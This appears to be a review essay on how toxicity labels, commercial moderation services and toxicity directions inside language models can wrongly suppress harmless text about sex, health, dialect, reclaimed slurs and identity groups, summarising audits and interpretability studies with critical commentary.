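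All the groups rated the same tweets, so the choice of tweets can't explain the difference. Some of the toxicity in these labels comes from labellers who don't know, or don't think about, whose English they are reading. However, the experiment can't show which ratings were right. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and the researchers note that some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

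In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found that Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in AAE. The researchers had expected Black annotators to be more lenient without any prompting. They had 641 Americans rate 15 posts, of which five were anti-Black, five were in AAE and five contained swear words. None of the beliefs they measured predicted how offensive annotators found the AAE posts. Scores on a scale of racist beliefs had a correlation of 0.09 with rating those posts as racist, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. People with high scores on the same scale rated the anti-Black posts as much less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), so here the labels err by missing abuse.

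In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. This time conservative annotators did rate the AAE posts as more offensive, with a regression coefficient of 0.14. But these posts could also contain swear words, and in the first study conservative and traditionally minded people objected more to swearing. Traditionalism had a correlation of 0.25 with how offensive they found that study's five swearing posts, one of which was "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt". The apparent reaction to dialect may therefore be partly a reaction to vulgarity, which can also make harmless posts like this one seem more offensive.

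### Reclaimed words

Members of a group also disagree about slurs that some of them have reclaimed. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, recruited 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to label 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. Each annotator labeled posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed. The questions included whether the slur was used in a derogatory way, and whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and if its author did not.

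The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.8 counts as high. Alpha never exceeded 0.33 on any question for any of the slurs. It was between 0.17 and 0.20 on whether to report a post by a fellow member of the group.

Part of the disagreement must come from the task. The annotators had no training and saw no surrounding conversation, and some posts used the words to mean cigarettes or dogs. The sample was also small, and the researchers recruited the annotators through networks for people who work in AI. But interviews with seven of the annotators suggest that they also disagreed because of their personal histories with the words, which clearer instructions wouldn't change.

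Annotators' answers depended on who the author was supposed to be, but a classifier given only the text gives one score. For posts containing the n-word, Perspective API's identity-attack score was close to the share of annotators who would report the post if its author were not Black, with an average difference of 0.14. The average difference from the share who would report it if the author were Black was 0.42.

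Using better-informed labellers might change which comments are labelled toxic without reducing how many are. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ respondents were more likely than others to flag a random comment from Reddit, Twitter or 4chan as toxic. In *A Study Towards Contextual Understanding of Toxicity in Online Conversations*, labellers judged a higher proportion of comments toxic when they had contextual information.

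### When the scheme counts sex as toxic

Toxicity is only one of the labels in Jigsaw's datasets. The Wikipedia data has six: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. For Civil Comments, TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists toxicity, severe toxicity, obscene, threat, insult, identity attack and sexually explicit.

Perspective API describes its sexually explicit category as covering references to sexual acts and body parts as well as lewd content in general. That could include both a description of a symptom, such as "My vulva has been swollen and sore since we had sex on Sunday", and mild erotica, such as "She slid his hand under her skirt and kissed him". A strict labeller might also mark the second as obscene, though neither of these invented sentences insults or threatens anyone.

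This does little harm if the labels stay separate, since the other labels don't affect a probe trained only on the toxicity label. But a researcher who wants a single yes-or-no label may count a comment as toxic if any of the labels applies, and then both sentences get the same label as the insults. The same can happen with newer schemes. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* lists "Toxic" and "Sexual" as separate safety attributes, and its definition of "Toxic" is close to Jigsaw's. A developer who blocks any text with a high score on either attribute is again treating the two as one category.

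Even the toxicity label on its own can include sexual content, because its definition depends on whether a comment would make people leave the discussion. An erotic sentence in a thread about parking charges might well drive them away, and a labeller could reasonably call it toxic there. A probe trained on the sentence without the thread cannot learn that the setting was the problem. A description of a symptom would be just as out of place in that thread, though it would be ordinary on a health forum.

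Nobody seems to have published a count of how many comments containing words such as "vagina", "period" or "condom" are labelled toxic. The closest of Borkan and colleagues' identity categories is disability, which includes mental illness but not sexual or reproductive health. There are direct counts for identity words and an experiment for dialect, but the argument about sexual health rests on the wording of the label schemes and the fact that many insults are sexual. Getting these counts would not require new labelling, because both Jigsaw datasets are public. With Civil Comments, researchers could check how many sexually explicit comments count as toxic even though they insult and threaten nobody.

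## Audits of abuse classifiers and moderation services

Skewed labels cause harm through the classifiers that companies train on them. Developers use these classifiers to filter text and evaluate models, and can also use them to reward a language model for replies that score low for toxicity. Researchers audit a classifier by running it on texts whose correct labels they already have and counting its mistakes.

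In one of the early audits, Dias Oliva and colleagues (2021) ran drag queens' tweets through Perspective API. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the result as systematic over-moderation of LGBTQIA+ communities and of counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate. Also in 2021, Röttger and colleagues found that the service struggled with counter-speech, negation and reclaimed slurs, but found no systematic bias against particular groups. Jigsaw has often retrained the service without announcing it, so both results may describe versions that no longer exist.

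### Five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues audited the moderation services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Perspective API. They sent about five million queries between March and August 2024, using texts from four public datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit abuse. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs or open insults. ToxiGen is partly machine-written. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmless texts that the service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful texts that it missed.

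| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
| Perspective API | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

(OpenAI's 33% is probably a misprint, since the accuracy of 70% published beside it would need a figure of about 54%.)

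A false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing the dataset. Perspective API flagged 3% of the harmless texts in Civil Comments and 42% of those in HateXplain. Civil Comments was an easy test because Jigsaw, which develops Perspective API, published the dataset, and the auditors used only comments on which all the labellers had agreed.

The audit also compared eight groups. The services tended to wrongly flag harmless text about Black and LGBTQIA+ people, but the highest false positive rates came from Google's service on ToxiGen, where it flagged up to 99% of the harmless texts about Jewish people and about disability. Of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385.

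The 99% may reflect Google's service recognizing a text's subject rather than mistaking the text for abuse. The service returns separate scores for 16 categories, which include "Health" and "Religion & belief" as well as "Toxic" and "Insult". Hartmann and colleagues used the highest score among the categories they considered relevant, including "Health" and "Religion & belief". A harmless sentence about Judaism could correctly score high for religion, and many harmless sentences about disability could score high for health. If those scores counted as flags, that would also explain why Google's service showed no large bias when the researchers swapped "Christian" for "Muslim", since both words are religious. The researchers found that result hard to reconcile with the 99%. A developer who blocked every text with a high score in any category would still lose the harmless text.

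The swap test gives clearer evidence on identity words because it changes only those words in each sentence. The researchers used 34 pairs of words, such as "gay" and "straight", in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts. LGBTQIA+ terms raised the scores of all five services. Replacing "straight" with "gay" added 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while "LGBTQ+" added only 0.05. Sentences with Latino terms mostly scored lower than those with "white" terms. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased, and Amazon's the most, especially on Muslim and Jewish terms.

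To find what triggered the flags, the researchers masked words in misclassified texts and measured how the scores changed. Two of them then sorted 928 false positives by apparent cause. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of the causes they recorded for Microsoft, 20% for Amazon and 6% for Perspective API. Counter-speech made up between 6% and 9% for every service. Reclaimed slurs made up 10% for OpenAI and none for Google or Perspective API. These are shares of the mistakes in a sample, so they don't show how often the services flag reclaimed slurs. Some of the flags may also have been correct. In 13% of the causes recorded for Perspective API, the researchers thought the supposedly harmless text was hateful, and in another 11% they were unsure.

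### Separating the group from the subject

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, considered only texts that a service should let through. Their measure of suppression for a group is

$$\frac{\text{false positive rate for texts about the group}}{\text{false positive rate for all texts}},$$

so 1 means that texts about the group fare no worse than the rest. For services that return scores instead of flags, they divided the group's median score by the overall median.

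The audit covered Perspective API, Google's and OpenAI's moderation services, Meta's Llama Guard (a language model trained for moderation), and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. It used 543,859 comments and posts, mostly short, and 23,722 longer texts, most of them plot summaries of films and television episodes. A summary counted as harmless if the film was rated PG-13 or milder, or if the episode had an equivalent television rating.

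Perspective API did best, with a worst ratio of 1.58, for comments about LGBT people. Proebsting and colleagues take this as a sign that Jigsaw's long work on the problem helped. For OpenAI's flags, the worst ratio on the short texts was 2.19, for non-Christian religions. The service wrongly flagged about 20% of all harmless short texts, which implies about 44% of the harmless ones about those religions. On the longer texts, its worst ratio was 5.05, for men, but it wrongly flagged only 3% of harmless texts overall, which implies about 15% of the harmless ones about men.

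The high ratio for men may reflect action plots more than any reaction to men. The researchers read 50 wrongly flagged longer texts for each service, and violence was the most common theme for most services, appearing in 29 of OpenAI's 50. The ratio compares texts that differ in many ways besides the group they mention.

A regression removes part of this problem by controlling for text length, dataset type, slurs and the other identity tags, but it doesn't control for violence or sex in the text. The coefficients imply that an LGBT tag multiplied the odds of a wrongful flag by about 1.7 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Llama Guard, and made no detectable difference for Claude. A non-Christian tag multiplied the odds by about 3.1 for OpenAI, 5.4 for Llama Guard and 3.8 for Claude.

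Template sentences avoid that problem. On the set that Dixon and colleagues had built, the ratio for LGBT words was 3.6 for both Perspective API's scores and OpenAI's flags. The ratio for words such as "straight" was also high, at 2.3 for Perspective and 1.8 for OpenAI, while the ratios for men were 0.5 and 0. OpenAI had trained its classifier on sentences of this kind, which brought its ratio close to zero for most groups but not for sexual orientation. So both classifiers seem to react to sexual orientation as a subject, and more strongly when the orientation isn't straight. Consistent with this, the services that report categories tended to flag both LGBT and straight texts as sexual.

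There is also some direct evidence on sex. Sexual content appeared in 25 of the 50 longer texts that OpenAI's service wrongly flagged, and in 12 of 50 harmless short texts that Perspective API gave high scores. These counts don't give a false positive rate for sexual content, because nobody counted the harmless sexual texts that passed. They also depend on accepting film ratings as the standard, and a company might reasonably want a stricter standard for a chatbot than a ratings board applies to films.

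Results also depend on the service. Fasching and Lelkes compared seven moderation systems on sentences about many groups, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*. Their classifications agreed more on sexual orientation, race and gender than on education, class or personal interests, and Mistral's system was the most likely to classify a text as hate speech.

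### Reclaimed slurs

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026) is the most recent of these audits. It reuses the 300 posts from *IYKYK* and follows the majority view of that study's community annotators, who judged the slur to be reclaimed in about 59% of the posts. The audit covers four moderation systems (OpenAI's omni-moderation, Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard) and four general-purpose models, with Perspective API for comparison. Most of the systems date from 2024, and the general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o, are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

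All the systems agreed poorly with the annotators, scoring between −0.10 and 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement. For the n-word, nearly every score was negative. WildGuard flagged all the reclaimed posts and nearly all the derogatory ones as harmful, so in practice it was detecting the slur. Its developers designed it for chatbot requests and replies, so this test is somewhat unfair. Llama Guard 3 assigned reclaimed and derogatory posts to much the same categories, overwhelmingly "Hate".

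The annotators are an unreliable standard here because they agreed so little with one another. The majority was often narrow, so a system could hardly match it closely. But this disagreement can't explain WildGuard's poor performance, or why the systems did worst on the n-word and best on the b-word, whose reclaimed use is more widespread outside the group it insults.

### Pregnancy and therapy

The problem looks milder for health questions. Balloli, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *RELIANCE*, collected 56 clinician-reviewed questions about pregnancy and the period after birth and paired them with transcripts of TikTok videos. Omni-moderation marked "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence, responding to the word "kicking" and missing the subject. But such errors were rare. Omni-moderation flagged 3.57% of the users' questions, equivalent to two in 56, while Llama Guard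 3 and ShieldGemma flagged none.

The researchers also checked language models' replies. Omni-moderation flagged 0.1% of them, ShieldGemma 0.5% and Llama Guard 3 4.2%. Llama Guard's flags were mostly for "specialized advice", which covers medical, legal and financial advice. As Balloli and colleagues point out, nearly every useful answer to these questions contains medical information, so it isn't clear why Llama Guard flagged so few. The low rates are reassuring about pregnancy, but may not hold for frank questions about sex or genital symptoms.

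Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran 258 counselling transcripts through the same three systems. Llama Guard 3 flagged 28% of them, omni-moderation 2% and ShieldGemma 1%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were again for specialized advice. Llama Guard was applying a written rule against professional advice to conversations that consist largely of such advice, which is a different fault from the one in the baby-kicks example because it wasn't misclassifying distress as hostility. A developer who didn't want these flags could drop the category.

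Kim and colleagues were more worried about what the systems missed. Two of the researchers had annotated the transcripts for harm, and omni-moderation caught only 9% of what they marked, ShieldGemma 3% and Llama Guard 34%. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on harmful and harmless cases, was between 0.51 and 0.53, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### Why a looser threshold is not enough

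Moderation services often miss abuse of the same people whose harmless text they wrongly flag, so flagging less could let more abuse through. Hartmann and colleagues found that all five services missed a good deal of implicit hate, particularly against LGBTQIA+ and disabled people. The services tend to flag identity words even in harmless text, but can miss an insult that doesn't use the usual words. Words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" helped hateful texts to pass.

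Suppose a classifier gives a toxicity score of 0.6 to "My brother is gay and we threw him a party" and 0.2 to a veiled insult about gay people. A threshold of 0.5 blocks the harmless sentence and allows the insult. Raising the threshold to 0.7 allows both, and lowering it to 0.1 blocks both. No threshold can get both right, because the classifier scores the harmless sentence as more toxic than the insult.

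A classifier's area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that it scores a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one. Google's AUC on HateXplain was 52%, barely better than chance, so moving the threshold would achieve almost nothing. Perspective API's AUC on ToxiGen was 83%, but at the threshold the auditors used, it missed 75% of the hateful texts and flagged 1% of the harmless ones. A stricter threshold would have caught more hate but flagged more harmless texts. This trade-off varies by group. Perspective API's AUC was 90% when half of the ToxiGen test set was about women, and 73% when half was about LGBTQIA+ people.

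Changing the written policy can have a similar effect to moving the threshold. ShieldGemma's policy is part of its prompt, so Chance and Chang added a statement there that reclaimed language is not a violation. The estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They regard this as a general loosening that risks letting more abuse through. That seems slightly harsh, since the fall was about twice as large for reclaimed posts, though the exception clearly affected both groups.

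### What replaces Perspective API

Jigsaw will close Perspective API within weeks, citing lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason. It stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another service. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, one participant recommends a feature that has a language model sort posts according to each community's own instructions.

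No single service has replaced Perspective API. *Bye Bye Perspective API* finds problems with all the main candidates. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets and, according to its documentation, may score profanity as toxic regardless of the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, but the company can change the model without changing the name developers use to call it. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let developers write their own policy, so the definition of abuse depends on the prompt.

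Unannounced changes were already a problem with Perspective API. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. An audit of a hosted service can go out of date in the same way, although Hartmann and colleagues got consistent results when they repeated two of their three experiments a few months later. *Bye Bye Perspective API* keeps some record of the service by releasing Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts.

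### From a classifier's mistake to a model's

A classifier's false positives suppress harmless text in a language model only if the classifier was used to develop the model or filters its output. How much harmless text is suppressed depends on how the classifier is used.

If a developer uses the classifier to filter training data, the overall rate at which it removes harmless text matters more than the ratio between groups. For example, a hypothetical filter that removes 2% of harmless text about gardening and 4% of harmless text about gay life has a ratio of 2, but it leaves 96% of the harmless text about gay life in the training data. If the rates were 20% and 40%, the ratio would be the same, but only 60% would remain.

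An output filter can block more harmless text than its error rate suggests. OpenAI recommends splitting long texts into chunks of under 2,000 characters, but Hartmann and colleagues note that it doesn't explain what to do when only one chunk is flagged. If a developer blocks the whole text whenever any chunk is flagged, and each harmless chunk has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, a harmless ten-chunk story will be blocked about 10% of the time.

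When a classifier's score is used as a reward signal, even differences below the flagging threshold matter. A sentence that scores 0.3 instead of 0.06 because it contains "gay" would pass most filters, and an audit that counts flags would record no error. But a model trained to lower its score would still be rewarded for avoiding the word.

Grading a model with the same classifier used in its training can hide the loss of harmless speech. If the classifier overrates the toxicity of mentions of gay people, a model that stops mentioning them gets a better toxicity score. *Bye Bye Perspective API* describes research in which Perspective API supplied the training labels and then graded the resulting models, so models that had inherited its errors could score well.

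None of these routes need apply to a toxicity direction learned from human labels, so the audits can't settle what such a direction contains.

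## What toxicity directions inside language models contain

To see what a toxicity direction has picked up from its labels, researchers can extract it from a trained model and list the words it makes more likely. The most detailed early study of this kind, by Lee and colleagues in 2024, examined GPT-2 medium. That model was small, already five years old and never a chat assistant, so the results are now of historical interest. Later studies have repeated parts of the work in larger models.

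### Reading a vector as words

A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its last-layer activation $x$ with that token's stored list $e_w$. If we add a vector $v$ to the activation, the score becomes

$$e_w \cdot (x + v) = e_w \cdot x + e_w \cdot v.$$

The second term doesn't depend on the text, so we can compute it for every token without running the model, then sort the results to find the tokens that $v$ promotes most. The sum is approximate because the model rescales the activation before scoring. The method is even less accurate for a vector from an earlier layer, because later layers can change its effect.

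The same trick works on a model's weights. Each of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers contains a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) with 4,096 neurons. Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, and the block adds

$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

to the activation. The function $f$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into something close to zero. The key determines how strongly the neuron responds to a text, and the value determines which words it then promotes.

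### Sex among the toxic vectors of GPT-2

Lee and colleagues first trained a toxicity probe on the last layer, using 90% of 561,808 Jigsaw comments. It classified 94% of the remaining comments correctly. That accuracy is less impressive if the classes are unbalanced. In the Wikipedia test set of Dixon and colleagues, for example, 9.6% of comments were toxic, so a classifier that labeled every comment non-toxic would have been correct about 90% of the time.

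The words the probe promotes most are swear words and a sexual insult, along with "holes", which is presumably a fragment of one of them. Nearly all began as vulgar words for sex or body parts, though people now use them mainly to abuse each other.

The researchers then kept the 128 neurons, out of 98,304, whose value vectors had the highest cosine similarity to the probe. Some of these promote insults. One most strongly promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". But a neuron in layer 19 promotes "orgasm", "missionary", "anal" and two obscenities, so it looks more like a neuron for sex than for hostility.

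To find what the 128 vectors have in common, Lee and colleagues stacked them into a matrix and applied singular value decomposition, which gives perpendicular axes ordered by how much of the vectors each accounts for. The first axis promotes swear words and "losers". The second promotes "sexually", "intercourse" and "nude", and the fragments "rogens" and "missive" (probably the end of "submissive"). The third promotes "sex", "breasts", "girlfriends", "vagina" and "boobs". Two of the three leading axes are about sex and women's bodies. Lee and colleagues remark on how gendered the third axis is and attribute this to the dataset and the model.

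Yang and colleagues repeated the decomposition in GPT-2 medium with their own probe, and their third axis was nearly the same: "sex", "boobs", "chicks", "sexy", "vagina", "breasts". The finding therefore doesn't depend on a single training run of the probe, although both studies used the same model and comments.

This finding doesn't establish that the probe itself contains sex. The 128 neurons all resemble the probe, but each also points partly in some other direction, and the decomposition picks up those other directions. If half the neurons pointed partly towards sex and half partly away from it, sex could be a leading axis without being part of the probe. Lee and colleagues didn't report how closely the two sexual axes line up with the probe.

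### What subtraction did, and what it left untested

To check that the vectors affect what GPT-2 writes, the researchers subtracted them one at a time from the last layer while the model continued 1,199 prompts chosen to bring out extremely toxic text. Perspective API scored the continuations.

| Change to the model | Toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
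| Subtract the probe | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| Subtract one neuron's value vector | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| Subtract the first axis | 0.268 | 23.48 |
| Train with DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |

The perplexities are close to one another because Lee and colleagues chose the strength of each subtraction to make them so.

The table has no results for subtracting the two sexual axes. Only the first axis was subtracted, and because it lies at right angles to the other two, subtracting it leaves an activation's position along them unchanged. This still achieved 89% of the probe's reduction in toxicity. Most of the measured benefit therefore seems to be available without subtracting the sexual axes, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to build a narrower method. The published examples also look harmless, though none is about sex or health. With one neuron's vector subtracted, GPT-2 followed "Holy" with "Cow" and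 "You are such a piece of" with "work".

The quality checks couldn't have detected much damage to those subjects. One measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, and the other measured how many words the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences shared with the originals. Subtracting the probe raised the loss by about 0.08 per token. In the earlier invented example, the overall loss rose by only 0.01 even though the model became much worse at predicting passages on sexual health.

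### From the probe to the preference data

The DPO model in the table was trained on 24,576 pairs of continuations that Lee and colleagues generated from Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation in each pair was GPT-2's most likely one. They generated the rejected one with PPLM, a technique that uses a classifier to steer a model's output. They used the toxicity probe as the classifier, so PPLM repeatedly shifted the model's activations during generation to raise the probe's toxicity score.

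The shift that raises a linear probe's confidence fastest is a step along its weights $w$. The generator was in effect steering GPT-2 towards the toxicity direction and anything else that direction contained. If the probe resembled the toy direction $t + 0.35b$, each unit of added hostility would add 0.35 units of sexual content. The preferred continuations were not steered this way, so sexual content would appear mainly in the rejected ones. DPO would then lower its probability along with that of the insults, since nothing in the training signal separates the two.

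The raters' labels can therefore influence a model that never sees them, through the probe and the text it helped to generate. The pair about a television advertisement, whose rejected half is a joke about a prostitute, fits the pattern. One pair is weak evidence, though, and nobody seems to have counted how many of the rejected continuations are sexual. A count would be easy because Lee and colleagues released the data.

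Yang and colleagues also used the pairs to train Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, the largest more than 20 times the size of GPT-2 medium, so a direction found in one small model shaped the training of much bigger ones. It is less clear that something similar happens in commercial assistants. Lee and colleagues note that preference data most commonly come from human feedback, which doesn't require a probe.

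### What DPO leaves in place

Lee and colleagues compared the model's weights before and after DPO and found almost no change, so the toxic vectors were still there. Every set of weights, including the toxic neurons' keys and values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original.

Those neurons now responded less strongly. Tiny changes across the earlier layers add up to an offset that moves the activation out of the region where the toxic keys respond. For example, a neuron whose key has a dot product of 2 with the activation adds roughly twice its value vector, but it adds almost nothing if the offset lowers the dot product to −3. The earlier value vectors had mostly shifted in the opposite direction to the offset. They still produce it because most neurons are nearly inactive at any moment, with slightly negative strengths, and multiplying the shift by a negative number reverses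 it.

A neuron that promotes "orgasm" is still there after DPO, so the model can still produce the word. Whether the neuron still activates in a harmless answer depends on when the offset appears. If the offset appears only after hostile prompts, a question about sexual health would get the same answer as before. If it appears after every prompt, the neuron could stop activating in that answer too. Lee and colleagues measured the neurons' responses only on prompts chosen to bring out toxic text, so their experiment can't show which is the case.

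Yang and colleagues doubt that the toxic neurons matter much. They took the original models and set the 256 neurons closest to the probe to the strengths they have after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. Across all neurons, 52% to 58% had moved away from the probe's direction after DPO, and the rest had moved towards it. When they followed the three axes separately in GPT-2, about 74% of neurons had moved away from toxicity along one axis and towards it along another, so they dropped the analysis. Their results therefore don't show whether DPO pushes GPT-2 away from the sexual axis at all.

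Another of their experiments helps show how much a toxicity direction needs sexual content to reduce toxicity. They built a direction from ten words by subtracting the average stored list for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome" from the average for five swear words. They then raised or lowered the strengths of 60% of the neurons by 1% each, depending on how each neuron's value vector lay relative to that direction. In the four models, this achieved between 76% and 94% of the toxicity reduction that the same procedure produced with the trained probe. On this test, then, a direction whose only toxic words are swear words has most of the probe's effect, though it may also promote some sexual words because some swear words have sexual origins.

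### Several directions in larger models

Before the GPT-2 study, *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace* (Wang, Sudhakar and Ji, 2021) had already found several toxic directions, seven in all, in BERT, a Google model that represents text but isn't designed to write it. A subspace is a set of directions together with all their combinations. Wang and colleagues made their own matched pairs by masking words in a toxic comment until a classifier no longer rated it toxic, so that "but hillary's a liar" became "but hillary's a" followed by a blank. To avoid masking the names of groups, they used a classifier that Dixon and colleagues had corrected with extra harmless examples. That correction covered identity terms but not words for sex or the body, so they may still have masked harmless uses of those words.

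In the larger models that Yang and colleagues studied, the probes mostly promote swear words, along with some unrelated tokens, such as "kommen" and "iyah" in Llama's list. But in Mistral, the neuron ranked 34th for similarity to the probe promotes "sexual", "sex", "girls", "women", "dating" and "porn", and at least three of those are ordinary words. The researchers counted a neuron as toxic if GPT-4o judged any of its top ten words to be toxic. They gave "sexual content" as an example of toxicity, alongside curse words and slurs, so a neuron for sex counts as toxic by definition.

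In *GloSS over Toxicity*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued for removing a single subspace shared by all layers, and found that suppressing individual neurons hardly helped. In a follow-up, *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), they deleted the 500 most toxic vectors. Toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model, because the remaining neurons can combine to produce the same output.

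GloSS starts like the layer-by-layer edit of Uppaal and colleagues, by comparing MLP outputs for 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and extracting the main directions of difference in each layer. It then finds the words most associated with each direction and scores the direction by the share of those words that appear on a list of bad words. It pools the high-scoring directions from all layers, reduces them to a few orthogonal directions, and projects these out of the MLP weights. The earliest layers have to be left unedited. In Mistral, starting the projection at layer 2 raised perplexity to 231.7, compared with 9.7 when starting at layer 3.

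The table shows results for seven models. The first four are from the 2025 paper, and the Qwen3 models are from the 2026 paper. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored the toxicity of the first ten tokens the models wrote. The last column gives the sexual, bodily and identity words from the lists for the two leading directions, leaving out swear words.

| Model | Directions removed | Toxicity before and after | Perplexity before and after | Sexual, bodily or identity words |
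|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 4 | 0.480, 0.208 | 29.70, 32.31 | none |
| GPT-J 6B | 5 | 0.453, 0.283 | 13.24, 14.52 | "males", "sexual", "vaginal", "sex", "females" |
| OPT 6.7B | 21 | 0.465, 0.352 | 14.67, 14.53 | "male", "female", "raped", "sexually" |
| Mistral 7B | 45 | 0.425, 0.271 | 7.49, 7.95 | "sexual", "sex", "porn", "penis", "rape", "biological" |
| Qwen3 4B | 12 | 0.471, 0.262 | 11.85, 14.03 | a pornographic term and sexual insults |
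| Qwen3 8B | 8 | 0.452, 0.253 | 10.60, 11.38 | a fragment of a word for pornography |
| Qwen3 14B | 14 | 0.469, 0.214 | 9.67, 10.14 | "sexually", "sexual", "pornography", "erotic", "sex", a slur for transgender women |

Sexual words appear in the toxicity directions of six of the seven models. In Mistral and the largest Qwen3 model, they make up most of the first direction and outnumber the swear words. The lists for GPT-J, OPT and Mistral include words that a doctor or a rape counsellor would find it hard to avoid.

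I would not rely on every row, because the 2026 paper's lists for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 match the 2025 lists for OPT and Mistral word for word.

 

Models with different vocabularies are unlikely to produce identical lists, so one of the papers presumably has the wrong labels. The table therefore leaves out Llama and Gemma, and the rows for OPT and Mistral may also be unreliable.

Duan and colleagues kept only directions that matched a list of bad words, so the directions they kept were guaranteed to match toxic vocabulary. They nevertheless take this match as compelling evidence that GloSS captures toxicity and removes nothing irrelevant. If the list contains sexual terms, as such lists often do, a direction that is simply about sex could match it too.

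Their evidence that all layers share the subspace has a similar weakness. They multiplied a direction from a middle layer by 100 and added it to average activations from the first and last layers. The top words for those activations then became swear words. But word scores are dot products, which add, so adding a large enough multiple of a direction that reads as swearing will make any vector read as swearing. Better evidence is that the directions they extracted from several middle and late layers were almost parallel.

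A control experiment shows that the subspace matters for toxicity. When the same number of random directions was removed from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, toxicity stayed at 0.473. This rules out that removing any set of directions of this size would reduce toxicity, but it can't show that the chosen directions contain only toxicity.

### An assault that becomes a theft

One example in the 2026 paper comes close to showing collateral suppression. The prompt is the start of a news report in which a woman says that a man "shoved his hand". Five of the six unedited models continue with him groping her, and the sixth produces a passage on the sin of masturbation. After the edit, five of the models describe a theft or an attempted one. The man reaches for her wallet, phone or purse, and Gemma's version includes the words "not her body". In the remaining model's version, he pulls a heart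 out of her chest.

Duan and colleagues present these as successes because the toxicity scores fall from around 0.9 to below 0.2. But a woman's report that a man groped her isn't abusive, so if toxicity means rude or disrespectful language, the original continuations should have scored low, apart perhaps from some crude wording. The classifier gave them high scores because of their subject, which the edit mostly removed. Two of the Qwen3 versions keep some of the sexual content. In the 8B version, the man's hand is still in her pants, though he is after her wallet, and in the 14B version, the thief also tries to kiss her.

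This is one prompt that the researchers picked, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The prompt also left the continuation open. A model that is more likely to mention theft when either crime would fit might still discuss assault when a user asks about it directly.

### Identity words, and a failed search

Identity words are rarer in these lists than sexual ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example of them in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on clean web text mixed with varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan. They then fitted probes on Jigsaw's comments and listed the 50 tokens closest to the probe direction. The tokens include "Sex", "Gay", "Jew" and "Jews", none of them a slur. The researchers counted only about 6 of the 50 as toxic for the model trained on clean text, and 11 for the one whose training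 included 4chan.

Li and colleagues think that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity poorly, in a direction that overlaps with those of other concepts. They demonstrated the effect in a tiny model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. A feature that was rare in the training data overlapped more with the others, and the overlap shrank as they added examples of it. They didn't measure overlap in Olmo, but their steering results there fit this explanation. In the model trained on 10% 4chan data, weak steering cut toxicity on one test from 49.5 to 16.3 and raised the loss by 0.03. In the model trained on clean text, strong steering cut toxicity only from 41.4 to 19.8 and raised the loss by 0.28. If they are right, filtering abuse out of the training data could make later steering do more unintended damage.

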